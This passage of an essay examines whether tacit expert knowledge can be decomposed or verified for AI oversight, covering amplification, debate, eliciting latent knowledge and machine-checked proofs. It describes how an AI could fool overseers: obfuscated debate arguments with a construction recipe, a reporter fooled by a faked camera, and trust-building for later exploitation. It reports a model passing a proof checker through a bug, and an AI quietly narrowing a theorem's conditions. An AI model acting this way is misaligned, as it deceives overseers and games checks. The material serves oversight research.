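The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, went further than Ryle. *Beyond intuitive know-how* (Tsai, 2022) reviews their account. In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), they described five stages of learning: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. Novices work from rules. When things are going normally, experts "do what normally works" without solving problems or making decisions. The brothers used "intuition" and "know-how" as synonyms for the understanding that comes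 effortlessly from seeing similarities with past experience. They later explained this understanding by analogy with neural networks. On this account, successful behaviour changes the connections between neurons so that similar situations produce similar responses, and the brain need not store memories of specific cases.

If they are right, an expert who lists the steps behind a snap judgment is coming up with them afterwards, because the judgment wasn't made in steps. Stuart Dreyfus noted that experienced cooks often struggle to break their work into steps for a beginner.

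Critics think that the Dreyfus brothers' theory leaves out too much conscious thought. The psychologist Fernand Gobet complained that it lacks a detailed mechanism and neglects search and planning. The philosopher Barbara Montero argues that experts often plan, monitor and deliberate while performing at their best, and that this need not get in their way. Wayne Christensen and colleagues propose that conscious control mostly handles strategy, while automatic processes mostly handle execution. The brothers did allow for deliberation, but only below the level of expertise, where people fall back on rules, or above it, where they test and refine an intuition they already have. Both sides agree that chess masters also think slowly, but Hubert Dreyfus thought that slow thinking confirms the intuitive move and rarely leads to a better one.

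The critics' view is more favorable to decomposition. If experts plan deliberately, they can write down at least part of the plan and pass it on. Only the work between the planned steps is then strictly intuitive, though it may still need an expert.

### Cognitive primitives

Rafael Harth's *Intuition*, a post on LessWrong, applies these ideas to factored cognition. Both HCH and debate contain a step that happens inside one person's head and that nobody can decompose. In HCH, a person has to solve a problem given the answers to its subquestions, and in debate the judge has to assess the final statement.

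Harth argues that flashes of insight like Ramanujan's are less special than they seem, because nearly all the steps in anyone's thinking are hidden. People catch a ball without being aware of working out its path, and picture a hammer without knowing how their brain made the image. Harth suggests that people speak of intuition when a result seems to need an explanation and they have none. Someone might feel sure that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. From then on they will cite the proof, though it cannot be why they first believed the conjecture.

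Operations like these are cognitive primitives, whose results people can see but whose workings they cannot inspect. Different people have different primitives. A programmer may know at once that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while someone else has to keep doubling, and may have to add 512 to itself in two stages. A professional chess player probably has primitives for sensing how promising a position is.

Since nobody can split a primitive, a scheme can either help its people develop new ones or manage with those they already have. New primitives usually come from talent and long experience, and Harth considers anything like the proverbial 10,000 hours out of reach for either scheme. Designers could start with experts, who already have many primitives, but the scheme could not add many more. Harth accepts that people would pick up some new primitives as the tree runs, because all learning probably involves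 a few.

Harth's dilemma is about people, but in amplification a model learns too. It trains on far more cases than any worker sees, so it could develop primitives that no person has. But its training answers come from people using the primitives they have, or from models imitating those people, so it has no better answers to learn from.

### Ordinary and expert competence

Some tacit competence is ordinary. Nearly every adult can read a plain sentence, see that 2 kilograms is more than 360 grams, and tell when one claim supports another, though few could explain how. Expert tacit competence, such as a radiologist's eye or a chess master's sense of a position, takes years to develop, and most people never acquire it. Carroll, Ryle and Polanyi showed that every step needs some kind of competence, but their arguments hold even if all of it is ordinary. In Carroll's story, Achilles says the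 youngest child in a high school would have the missing skill.

In the street puzzle that Ramanujan solved, someone who remembers school algebra can check the step that multiplies by eight and adds one by expanding (2n + 1)² to 4n² + 4n + 1, even if they have never heard of Pell's equation. Thinking of that step takes much more experience than checking it.

Decomposition also divides the gap between premises and conclusion into smaller ones, which Achilles never tries to do. Each time the Tortoise balks, Achilles adds a statement that the conclusion follows, which leaves the same gap and one more premise to keep in mind. A good teacher would add an intermediate result instead, and could keep dividing the gaps until the pupil was able to cross each one. The regress shows that some gap will always remain, but not that the last gaps are too wide for an ordinary person.

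In some fields, every small step may still depend on tacit judgment. Someone could split the reading of a chest scan into questions about each region, such as whether there is a shadow in the upper left lung and whether its edge is ragged. But an untrained person may be unable to tell a shadow from a blood vessel, and smaller questions about the same patch may not help. The regress arguments don't show whether a finer split would reach questions that anyone can answer. That depends on the field and on whether anyone can find the split.

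A scheme that shows its workers only tiny fragments may also keep them from using skills that every adult has, such as understanding a request, the skill Dai worried about.

### Steps that a machine carries out

A regress stops if something can take the step without consulting another rule. A computer that holds the statements "A" and "if A then Z" adds "Z" because its program makes it do so. The Tortoise could not delay it by asking for another premise, because the rule is part of how the machine works, not a statement on its list. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) describes code as the first medium that lets people write down know-how and have the machine that reads it carry it out. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese uses programs to explain what it might mean to know a fact in a practical way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her proposal, a program breaks a task into the smallest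 operations its system can already perform.

Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects to ending the regress by calling the last operation automatic, because this leaves it a mystery why the operation succeeds. The objection has force when the operation happens in a person's head, where nobody can inspect it, but much less when a short program performs it, because engineers can show why each of the program's operations, given true statements, produces only true ones. Proof checkers, programs that test every step of a formal proof, depend on this.

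But machines can take over steps in this way only once somebody has made them exact, and people still have to judge whether the exact version captures the original question. Language models can also take steps that nobody has made exact, but not by following rules that anyone wrote. If the choices that a model learns to imitate in amplification were tacit judgments, the scheme has replaced a skill that a person cannot explain with a model's imitation of it, which nobody can explain either.

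### Trusting a judgment by its results

Asking for reasons doesn't solve the problem. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts a craftsman, who knows that she cannot explain her skill, with a language model, which produces fluent explanations whether or not they reflect how it reached its answer. People do something similar when they cite a proof they found after they were convinced. This is harmless in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone became convinced. But if a judge says that a plan "looks safe" and then supplies reasons, those may not be why the judge reached that verdict, and the plan may be unsafe even if every reason is true.

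Another expert could examine the judge, but then someone has to vouch for that expert. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes this problem with agents that can each tell some inputs apart but not others. Suppose two scans look identical to a novice, and a radiologist calls one normal and the other abnormal. The novice learns that the radiologist sees a difference, but not whether she is right. According to the paper, supervised agents cannot verify that their supervisor answers such cases correctly.

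Designers can still compare judgments with outcomes, such as a biopsy result, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose someone makes 300 judgments with known answers and gets every one right. If their true error rate were 1%, they would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, so designers can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. But Ought's imagined tree has 10,101 people. If each made one judgment, a 1% error rate would mean about 100 mistakes. To expect only about one mistake, designers would need an error rate near one in 10,000, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 30,000 judgments without a mistake.

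Many mistakes would do no harm, and other workers would catch some. Even so, the calculation is a reason to prefer ordinary judgments to expert ones when possible. Designers can cheaply collect 30,000 comparisons of two quantities, since they already know the answers, but 30,000 diagnoses with confirmed outcomes would be expensive. Many people can also make ordinary judgments, so designers can check where they disagree. Copies of one person or model are much less useful for this because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

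A judge's good record is evidence only about cases like the ones in the test. Even the Dreyfus brothers, who thought highly of expert intuition, said that it works well only under normal conditions. An AI that learns to win a judge's approval may produce the arguments that the judge gets wrong, and a test made from everyday questions would contain few of them. Before relying on the judge, designers can have people or other models search for misleading arguments. If the search finds none, a more capable AI might still fool the judge.

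## The view that enough explicit steps can rebuild what intuition does

People who hold this view can accept that every small step takes some skill nobody can state. They think ordinary skill is enough if people apply it many times in the right order. Christiano calls a set of simple reasoning steps universal if people can combine them to produce arbitrarily sophisticated thinking. If such a set exists, the loss of an expert's skill need not be permanent. A tree of workers with no feel for French could study sentences alongside their translations, as a linguist studies an unfamiliar language, and gradually work out what the translator knew.

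### Finding the right algorithm

Workers in Ought's workspaces can split up arithmetic problems. To find 47 × 36, a worker asks one helper for 47 × 30 and another for 47 × 6, then adds 1,410 and 282. Workers can also run any computer program. One looks up the current instruction, another fetches the number it refers to and a third writes down the result, and none of them needs to know what the program is for. If a chess master's intuition is a computation in the brain, a large enough tree of workers could in principle carry out the same computation.

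The fact that a tree of workers can run any program is weaker support for this view than it seems, because a box of electronic switches can do the same. People also have to find the right program, and Ought's main suggestion was to use the tree for that search as well. A worker with a hard question first asks what approach to take, then asks someone else to apply the answer. The approach can be far too long for the worker to read, since the worker only passes on a pointer to it. Putting more work into the question about approaches could change the method completely, and workers can also ask how best to look for approaches.

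This might help with the French idiom about the rabbit. Workers looking for a way to translate French could try going word by word on a thousand sentences with published translations, see where that fails, and propose looking up longer phrases. Nobody would need to suspect this particular idiom in advance. But the search works only because the workers can compare their results with good translations. If nobody had the right answers, they would have to judge an approach by how promising it looks, a skill that experts struggle to explain.

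Christiano wanted the steps to be very small. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* works out the effect of limiting workers to about 100 million possible messages, the number he thought was probably safe. A worker could see two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or about six pixels of a coarse grey image. Designers could then replace the worker with a table that lists the worker's response to every possible message. Anyone who expects this version to work must therefore expect a lookup table to think if people consult it enough times.

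Christiano argued that such a table must exist if people can reason their way to anything, since it could cover every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. He was less sure that anyone would find a small one. He gave about a 50% chance that amplification, if it works well, would use a core of steps that people understand. Otherwise he expected a messy core learned from people, which would still contain tacit knowledge in the form of many human responses that nobody had explained.

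He also tried the idea on perception, in an informal game where two debaters argued about what was in a picture that the judge could not see. A debater might say that it showed a cat because it had pointed ears, and then that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separated the left ear from the background. If the debaters ended up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge could look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same tree in reverse, from pixels up to "cat". However, the debaters had recognised the cat by sight before they began arguing. The game suggests that explicit steps can convey a perceptual judgment to someone else, but it did not test whether people could reach the judgment that way.

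### Imitating a tree that is too large to run

Splitting questions so finely makes the work grow very quickly. If every worker asks eight subquestions, there are eight workspaces on the first level below the original question, 64 on the second and about 1.07 billion (8¹⁰) on the tenth. At 15 minutes per workspace, people would take roughly 150,000 working years to answer one question. Automating nine out of every ten workspaces would still leave more than 100 million for people to do.

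Distillation avoids this by training a series of models, each of which learns the answers that a person reached with help from eight copies of the previous one. Each model therefore imitates a tree one level deeper than the last. After ten rounds, the latest model stands in for the tree of a billion workspaces, although nobody has handled more than eight replies per question. If each round needs 100,000 example questions, ten rounds take a million answers from people and eight million from models, which is less than 1% of the work of running the full tree once.

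Small errors can build up. Suppose that each answer depends on eight replies, that 1% of replies are wrong, and that a single wrong reply spoils the answer. About 8% of answers are wrong after the first round. If the next model copies those errors, 47% are wrong after a second round and 99% after a third. Workers can ask the same question in several ways and compare the replies, but this helps only if the models' errors differ.

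A reader of Ought's proposal asked why anyone should split questions if training keeps only the final answers. A small group of experts, working normally, could supply the same kind of examples more efficiently. That seems right for questions that experts can answer, unless designers distrust the experts' unstated reasoning. The reader accepted that splitting makes sense when the whole task is too hard for a person.

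Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, hoped that efficient imitation would let the project succeed where hand-coded AI had failed. But hand-coded AI failed both because of its cost and because its programmers struggled to write down what experts, and even ordinary people, know. Distillation makes an explicit method more efficient once someone has found it, but a method that nobody knows how to write down could be found only by searching for better approaches. Stuhlmüller also expected that some domains would "almost certainly resist efficient distillation", even with much better machine learning than existed in 2018.

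### The precedent of AlphaGo Zero

Distillation has worked very well in board games. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying any human games. Given a position, its neural network immediately produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search then used these estimates to explore possible continuations, running 1,600 simulations for each move in practice games. The search usually chose better moves than the network did alone, so DeepMind trained the network to give higher probability to the search's moves and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

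With search, the finished program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means a player should win about ten games for every one lost. The network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055, which gave it roughly a one in 200,000 chance of beating the full program. But the network alone was almost as strong as the first version of AlphaGo, which had a rating of 3,144 and used extensive search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

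Later chess networks learned even more of what search provides. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network on 10 million games in which Stockfish, a chess program that relies on search, had evaluated the moves. The network did no search, yet it reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other chess programs was only 2,299, so it still lacked some of what search provides.

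In these cases explicit steps produced something very like a master's intuition. This is good evidence that distillation works, but weaker evidence that people can find the steps. The rules of Go already determine how one position leads to the next, and programmers already knew how to search through positions. Each game also has a winner, so training could use the result to correct the network whenever the search was wrong about a game. An open question, such as whether a research plan is sound, may have no such result to train on.

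Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point in a 2018 exchange with Christiano. He imagined a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. Designers train a second network to jump to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, then run it for another 200 and repeat. If the original network stops improving after a certain point, this procedure only reaches that point sooner, and nothing outside the network shows that its play has stopped improving. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he thought that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had little time.

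### Workers running code they do not understand

Yudkowsky's larger worry was that a tree could become very capable without anyone in it knowing what it was doing. He imagined workers who know arithmetic and have only one day, long enough to learn algebra, and asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using second derivatives without writing them all out, since a network with a million adjustable numbers has a trillion of them. Acceleration is a helpful metaphor for one second derivative, but Yudkowsky doubted that any metaphor would let someone who had never learned calculus use the method in an engineering design. He thought the workers could succeed only by operating a program much smarter than themselves, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

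If so, the workers' good intentions would not make the system safe. Yudkowsky compared the tree to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The room may understand Chinese, but the person inside cannot use it to order the food they like. Similarly, workers who do not understand an optimisation method cannot tell whether the system is using it for good or evil. Letting them refuse steps would not help, because they would not know which ones to refuse.

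Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts can make an untrustworthy whole, but thought the danger comes from specific kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever message will win a worker's approval. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't carry out such searches and combine them in ways that add ability without adding a dangerous search. He accepted that if the workers carried one out anyway, the designers would be "back to square one". He saw his disagreement with Yudkowsky as one about how far people can break down thinking, and wanted to settle it with simple tasks on which their expectations differed. He thought decomposition could manage tasks that looked harder to him than inventing Hessian-free optimisation.

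Yudkowsky's objection shows why a tree's ability to run any algorithm is not enough for oversight. Somebody in the tree must also understand the knowledge encoded in the algorithm. A tree that reproduced a neural network by multiplying its numbers together would have all the network's intuitions, but overseers would have learned nothing about them.

### Knowing everything that another reasoner knows

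Christiano tried to make this requirement precise in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, one reasoner epistemically dominates another if an observer who trusts the first would never change their mind on hearing what the second believes. In symbols, for any quantity X with a limited range,

𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ]

Here 𝔼 is the observer's expectation, 𝔼₁ is the first reasoner's, and Φ is any simple fact about what the two reasoners believe. Suppose HCH gives a conjecture a 70% chance of being true, and an AI that thinks like Ramanujan gives it 95%. If HCH dominates the AI, an observer who hears both numbers should settle on 70%. An observer who moves up to 80% must think the AI knows something HCH missed. Christiano did not require HCH to be more accurate about everything, because even a much better-informed reasoner will sometimes be unlucky.

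In the comments on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan*, Dai doubted that HCH could do this with only a fixed multiple of the AI's computation, as Christiano hoped, because explaining why an opaque method works might require new theory. If the computation needed grew with the square of the AI's size, for example, an AI a thousand times larger would require a million times as much. Dai also suspected that an overseer who understood everything a network was doing would in effect be programming it by hand, one small change at a time, which seemed unlikely to keep up with ordinary machine learning.

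Christiano replied that HCH needs to have the knowledge a computation contains, but does not need to understand everything the computation does. For example, linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet running it is much easier than designing the same model by hand.

Other cases are harder. *Towards formalizing universality* describes a forecasting method that fills in a large table of numbers subject to constraints, then uses one cell as the chance that the stock market will rise. There is an argument for why this should work, but it could be much harder to find than the method itself, and Christiano doubted that every good method has such an argument. HCH would have to notice that the forecasts are accurate, then work out what the other cells refer to by trying different interpretations. He hoped this would not be much harder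 than finding the method.

The same approach could apply to Ramanujan's hunches. If hunches about theorems keep turning out to be provable, HCH can start to trust them. Trust is harder to justify when the hunches also suggest facts that nobody can check. Christiano thought HCH could still reason that "these hunches are true" is a simpler explanation of their record than "these hunches are true only where we can check". Dai objected that the second explanation might keep a probability of almost 50%, far too high for a scheme that relies on many such inferences. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and said that being wrong in the unchecked cases would probably not be catastrophic unless the source of the hunches was trying to cause harm. He considered the hard case to be an AI that gave true answers to earn trust it meant to exploit later. Even if HCH can justify trusting hunches by their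 record, it has not rebuilt the intuition out of explicit steps.

### Knowledge that costs less to learn than to explain

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, describes a problem that remains even if debate and amplification work as their designers hope. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the machinery and predicting what the cameras will show. Designers want a "reporter" that answers questions about the vault, such as whether the diamond is still there, and they train it on cases where people know the answer. A reporter that gives the answers a person watching the video would believe does as well in training as one that answers from the AI's knowledge. If a thief then fools the camera with a convincing fake, the first reporter would report that the diamond is safe.

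To tell the two apart, designers need cases that would fool an ordinary observer but whose answers they know. They could get these by improving people's understanding with AI assistants, trained through debate or amplification, that run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain the results. ARC calls this "doing science". But gradient descent, the process that adjusts a neural network during training, may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than science needs. ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could take far more computation to train.

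ARC wanted a method that adds little to the cost of training, since developers may not use an expensive one. Suppose the vault's AI learns that a certain pattern of activity will corrupt a computer's memory through a quirk of its transistors. If explaining the quirk takes a hundred times as much compute as learning it, people with limited compute will never find out about it. They then cannot label the cases in which it matters, and a reporter that uses only what people can understand will pass every test. Explicit steps could in principle have conveyed this knowledge, but the AI acquired it with less compute.

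This is a worst-case argument. ARC rejects a proposal once it can describe one plausible case where the proposal fails, and it did not measure how much effort explanations take. ARC also saw reason for hope, because understanding something can be much easier than discovering it. People might take tens of thousands of years to discover the rules of a simulated universe, but only a few years to understand its code if they were given it and could watch it run. They would still have to find familiar things in the code, and the best model of the world might not contain anything that corresponds neatly to "diamond". This difficulty also affects imitative generalisation, a proposal for having people adopt what a network has learned.

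ARC has since pursued a plan that depends less on people understanding what an AI knows. Researchers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that holds up against attempts to fool it, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate seemed to need much less explanation, because a judge follows only one path through an argument and relies on the opponent to find the weak point. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people debated physics problems. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them. The researchers found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters said something ambiguous and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the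 researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had not seen the later part of the debate.

They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes them, both debaters know that the answer to at least one subproblem is wrong, but neither knows which. A debater can build one as follows:

1. To defend a false claim F, choose a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false.
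2. Assert both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A, then F", and otherwise it is A itself.
3. Split each of these statements in a similar way, using new uncertain claims. There are now four statements, and still only one is false.

After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements. The opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a judge who checks ten statements at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one.

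Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be wrong, but a debater who could always tell which one was wrong could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about the physics problems, where they could build dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones.

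Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Two honest arguments already had about 30 statements when they were less than half written. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single statement to rule for the honest side. The dishonest debater can attack such an argument by saying it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Checking one more statement settles little, because nearly all the statements in a dishonest argument are also true.

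An expert may have a good sense of which argument to trust. Someone who has solved many physics problems might feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. But this feeling comes from experience, and the expert may have no argument for it that a layperson could follow. In a debate, the expert has to either justify the intuition to the judge or build a much longer argument without it, and even the expert might not be able to find a mistake in that longer argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that experts can be justifiably 90% sure of far more answers than they can prove to a layperson with the same confidence. An honest debater can therefore lose despite knowing the right answer.

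This greatly reduces what debate could achieve. Ideal debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE, but Barnes and Christiano now thought that debaters with limited computing power could settle only those in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the problems where one side can write out a proof short enough for the judge to check using random sampling. Amplification has a similar weakness. A tree may include questions that the model cannot answer, and designers cannot always tell such a tree from a good one without expanding it fully.

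The evidence comes from a few physics problems, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It shows that debaters cannot always refute a false argument, but not how often a capable AI could make one that goes unrefuted.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. A prover defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the subclaim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a judge can check.

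Suppose a dishonest prover's conclusion depends on 100 subclaims all being true. One is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator knows which, so the prover cannot exploit the estimator's ignorance. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only about 37%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without finding the false subclaim.

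But the estimator could give the same probabilities when all 100 subclaims are true. Each probability is then off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains little by disputing any of them, yet the true conclusion still looks doubtful. The protocol therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not greatly change the main claim's. A conclusion that rests on 100 separate pieces of evidence, any 60 of which would be enough, is stable, unlike one that rests on a chain of 100 steps that must all hold. If the honest side has a stable argument, it can win without much more computation than its opponent.

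This deals with half of the problem. A dishonest prover can no longer win just by hiding a mistake, but an honest expert whose only explicit argument is a long chain of steps may still fail to convince the judge. One commenter praised the theory but did not think it solved the original physics examples. Judges could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it was hard to do this and still accept the honest arguments that look the same.

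Early attempts to train models this way have gone badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with one to eight billion parameters as provers and estimators, using reading-comprehension questions about passages several thousand words long. Stronger models judged the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy in the main experiment stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed during training. In a sample debate between the three-billion-parameter models, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

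Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, but they argue that the failures are structural and not just a matter of scale, because training may never find a strategy that would be best in theory. Their experiments cannot establish that the failures are structural. The models were far smaller than the leading models of 2026, the debates were shallow, and training on the largest model stopped after 120 rounds, which took four days. The experiments also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the protocol's main purpose remains untested. Guan and Hou suggest training an estimator that gives reliable probabilities before testing it on deep arguments with hidden flaws.

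## The view that intuition can stay whole if its results are checked

A tree of workers tries to rebuild an expert's judgment by answering small questions. The alternative is to leave the judgment whole and ask for a certificate, something supplied with the answer that lets others confirm it without knowing how it was found. Overseers could then accept answers they would never have reached themselves, from a person or machine whose thinking they don't follow. Even the LessWrong post that doubted whether HCH could match Ramanujan's intuitions said that explicit steps are enough to verify his results.

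*LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper about an AI system that writes machine-checked proofs, takes this view of mathematics. It argues that when an AI discovers a proof, the machine-checked version guarantees its correctness, not the prose. Mathematics is the most favourable test of the view because its certificates are unusually strong and AI systems produced some enormous ones in late 2026.

### Finding and checking

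The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them could try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes, and would fail 23 times before reaching 89, which gives 97. Someone who already has both primes needs only one multiplication to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. For a product of two 20-digit primes, the same search would go through more than 200 quadrillion smaller primes, while long multiplication takes 400 one-digit products and some addition. Much faster factoring methods exist, but checking is still easier, and the check is the same whether the factors came from a calculation or a hunch.

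Other claims have no such obvious certificate. If someone says that 8,633 has no prime factor below 80, no multiplication will confirm it, but a sceptic can try dividing by each of the 22 primes in that range. Checking a claim about infinitely many numbers this way would never end, but a mathematical proof covers every case in a finite number of steps.

Mathematicians have long separated insight from proof in this way. Henri Poincaré recalled in 1908 that an idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus. He felt completely certain of it, and worked out the proof when he got home. He warned that the same feeling had sometimes deceived him, and that he found out only when he tried to write a proof. Jacques Hadamard, who collected such accounts in a 1945 book, described a solution that came to him when a noise woke him. He too treated verification as a separate stage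 after the insight.

AI systems need this second stage even more than Poincaré did. *LeanMarathon* cites a Google DeepMind effort to solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of 200 candidate solutions that graders marked correct or incorrect, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". A system with that record can still be very useful if somebody can tell the 13 good solutions from the rest.

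### How a computer checks a proof

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, so that a computer can check them all. Lean is the proof-checking system mathematicians use most. Its kernel, a small central program, checks each step, and a shared library called Mathlib supplies nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

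A formal proof is thus also a decomposition, and a far finer one than Ought's, but the splitting happens after the discovery. Whoever found the result may have relied on intuition throughout, as long as someone can write out the steps afterwards. Until recently, writing them out was laborious. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic had its AI, Claude, formalise the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own.

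Writing out the steps also exposes mistakes that informal judgment misses. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several AI reviewers missed gaps in two arguments in a draft of the paper. The author then asked GPT-5.6-Sol to formalise the paper, which exposed the gaps on the second day. The model repaired them and went on to formalise almost all of the paper. The author concluded that agreement among AI systems "is not a certificate of correctness", although the same systems can find and fix such gaps through formalisation.

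The checker itself could be wrong. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the work. Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone had asked it to. But Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, identified at least three earlier "proofs" by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that had passed only because of a bug in the software around the kernel. Training that rewards a model for passing a check also rewards it for finding holes in the check, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to cheat.

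Lean's developers have since fixed that bug. The more general remedy is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, since a flaw in one is unlikely to be in all of them. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a spanning-tree example

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, is a complex number with real part ½. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in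 Lean*).

Within a day the Lean community had certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison programs.
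4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers, including con-leche.

Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker processed the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Finding the proof had taken months, during which Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude. Nobody who ran the checks had to know which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude, or to trust either of them.

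Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it had passed every check by the next day, including checks by six kernels. The group also posted a more readable edition four times as long. Both versions certify the same claims equally well, so a certificate's length is a poor guide to its strength, though it matters a great deal to readers who hope to learn from it.

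On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Torres notes that Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Readers could be sure of Alpöge's result without following it, but they could not be sure of Masullo's proof even though they could follow his reasoning.

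Proof that one answer is correct may not prove that the method that produced it always works. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Suppose the links between three towns have length 1 from A to B, 2 from B to C and 3 from A to C. The minimum spanning tree uses the first two. To check this, one confirms that the unused link is at least as long as each link on the route it would bypass. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have known how to run this check on any network in time proportional to the number of links.

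Now suppose an AI produced a new algorithm for finding these trees and claimed that it, too, always runs in linear time. The quick check would confirm the tree for one network, but the claim about speed covers every possible network, so it needs a proof. If the AI wrote that proof in ordinary prose, experts would have to read and check it. They would not need to know where the idea came from, but they would draw on knowledge from years of training in the field, much of it probably tacit.

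### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. In the Riemann case, programs settled the second, third and fourth of the community's criteria, but the first depended on experts reading the statement and judging it correct.

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. The intended theorem is that √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for all non-negative numbers a and b. Suppose an AI writes the condition as a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1. The new statement is still true, and Lean will accept the proof, but it no longer covers a = ¼ and b = 1. If the altered condition sits among thousands of lines of code, a reader who sees only the label "proved" will not notice it.

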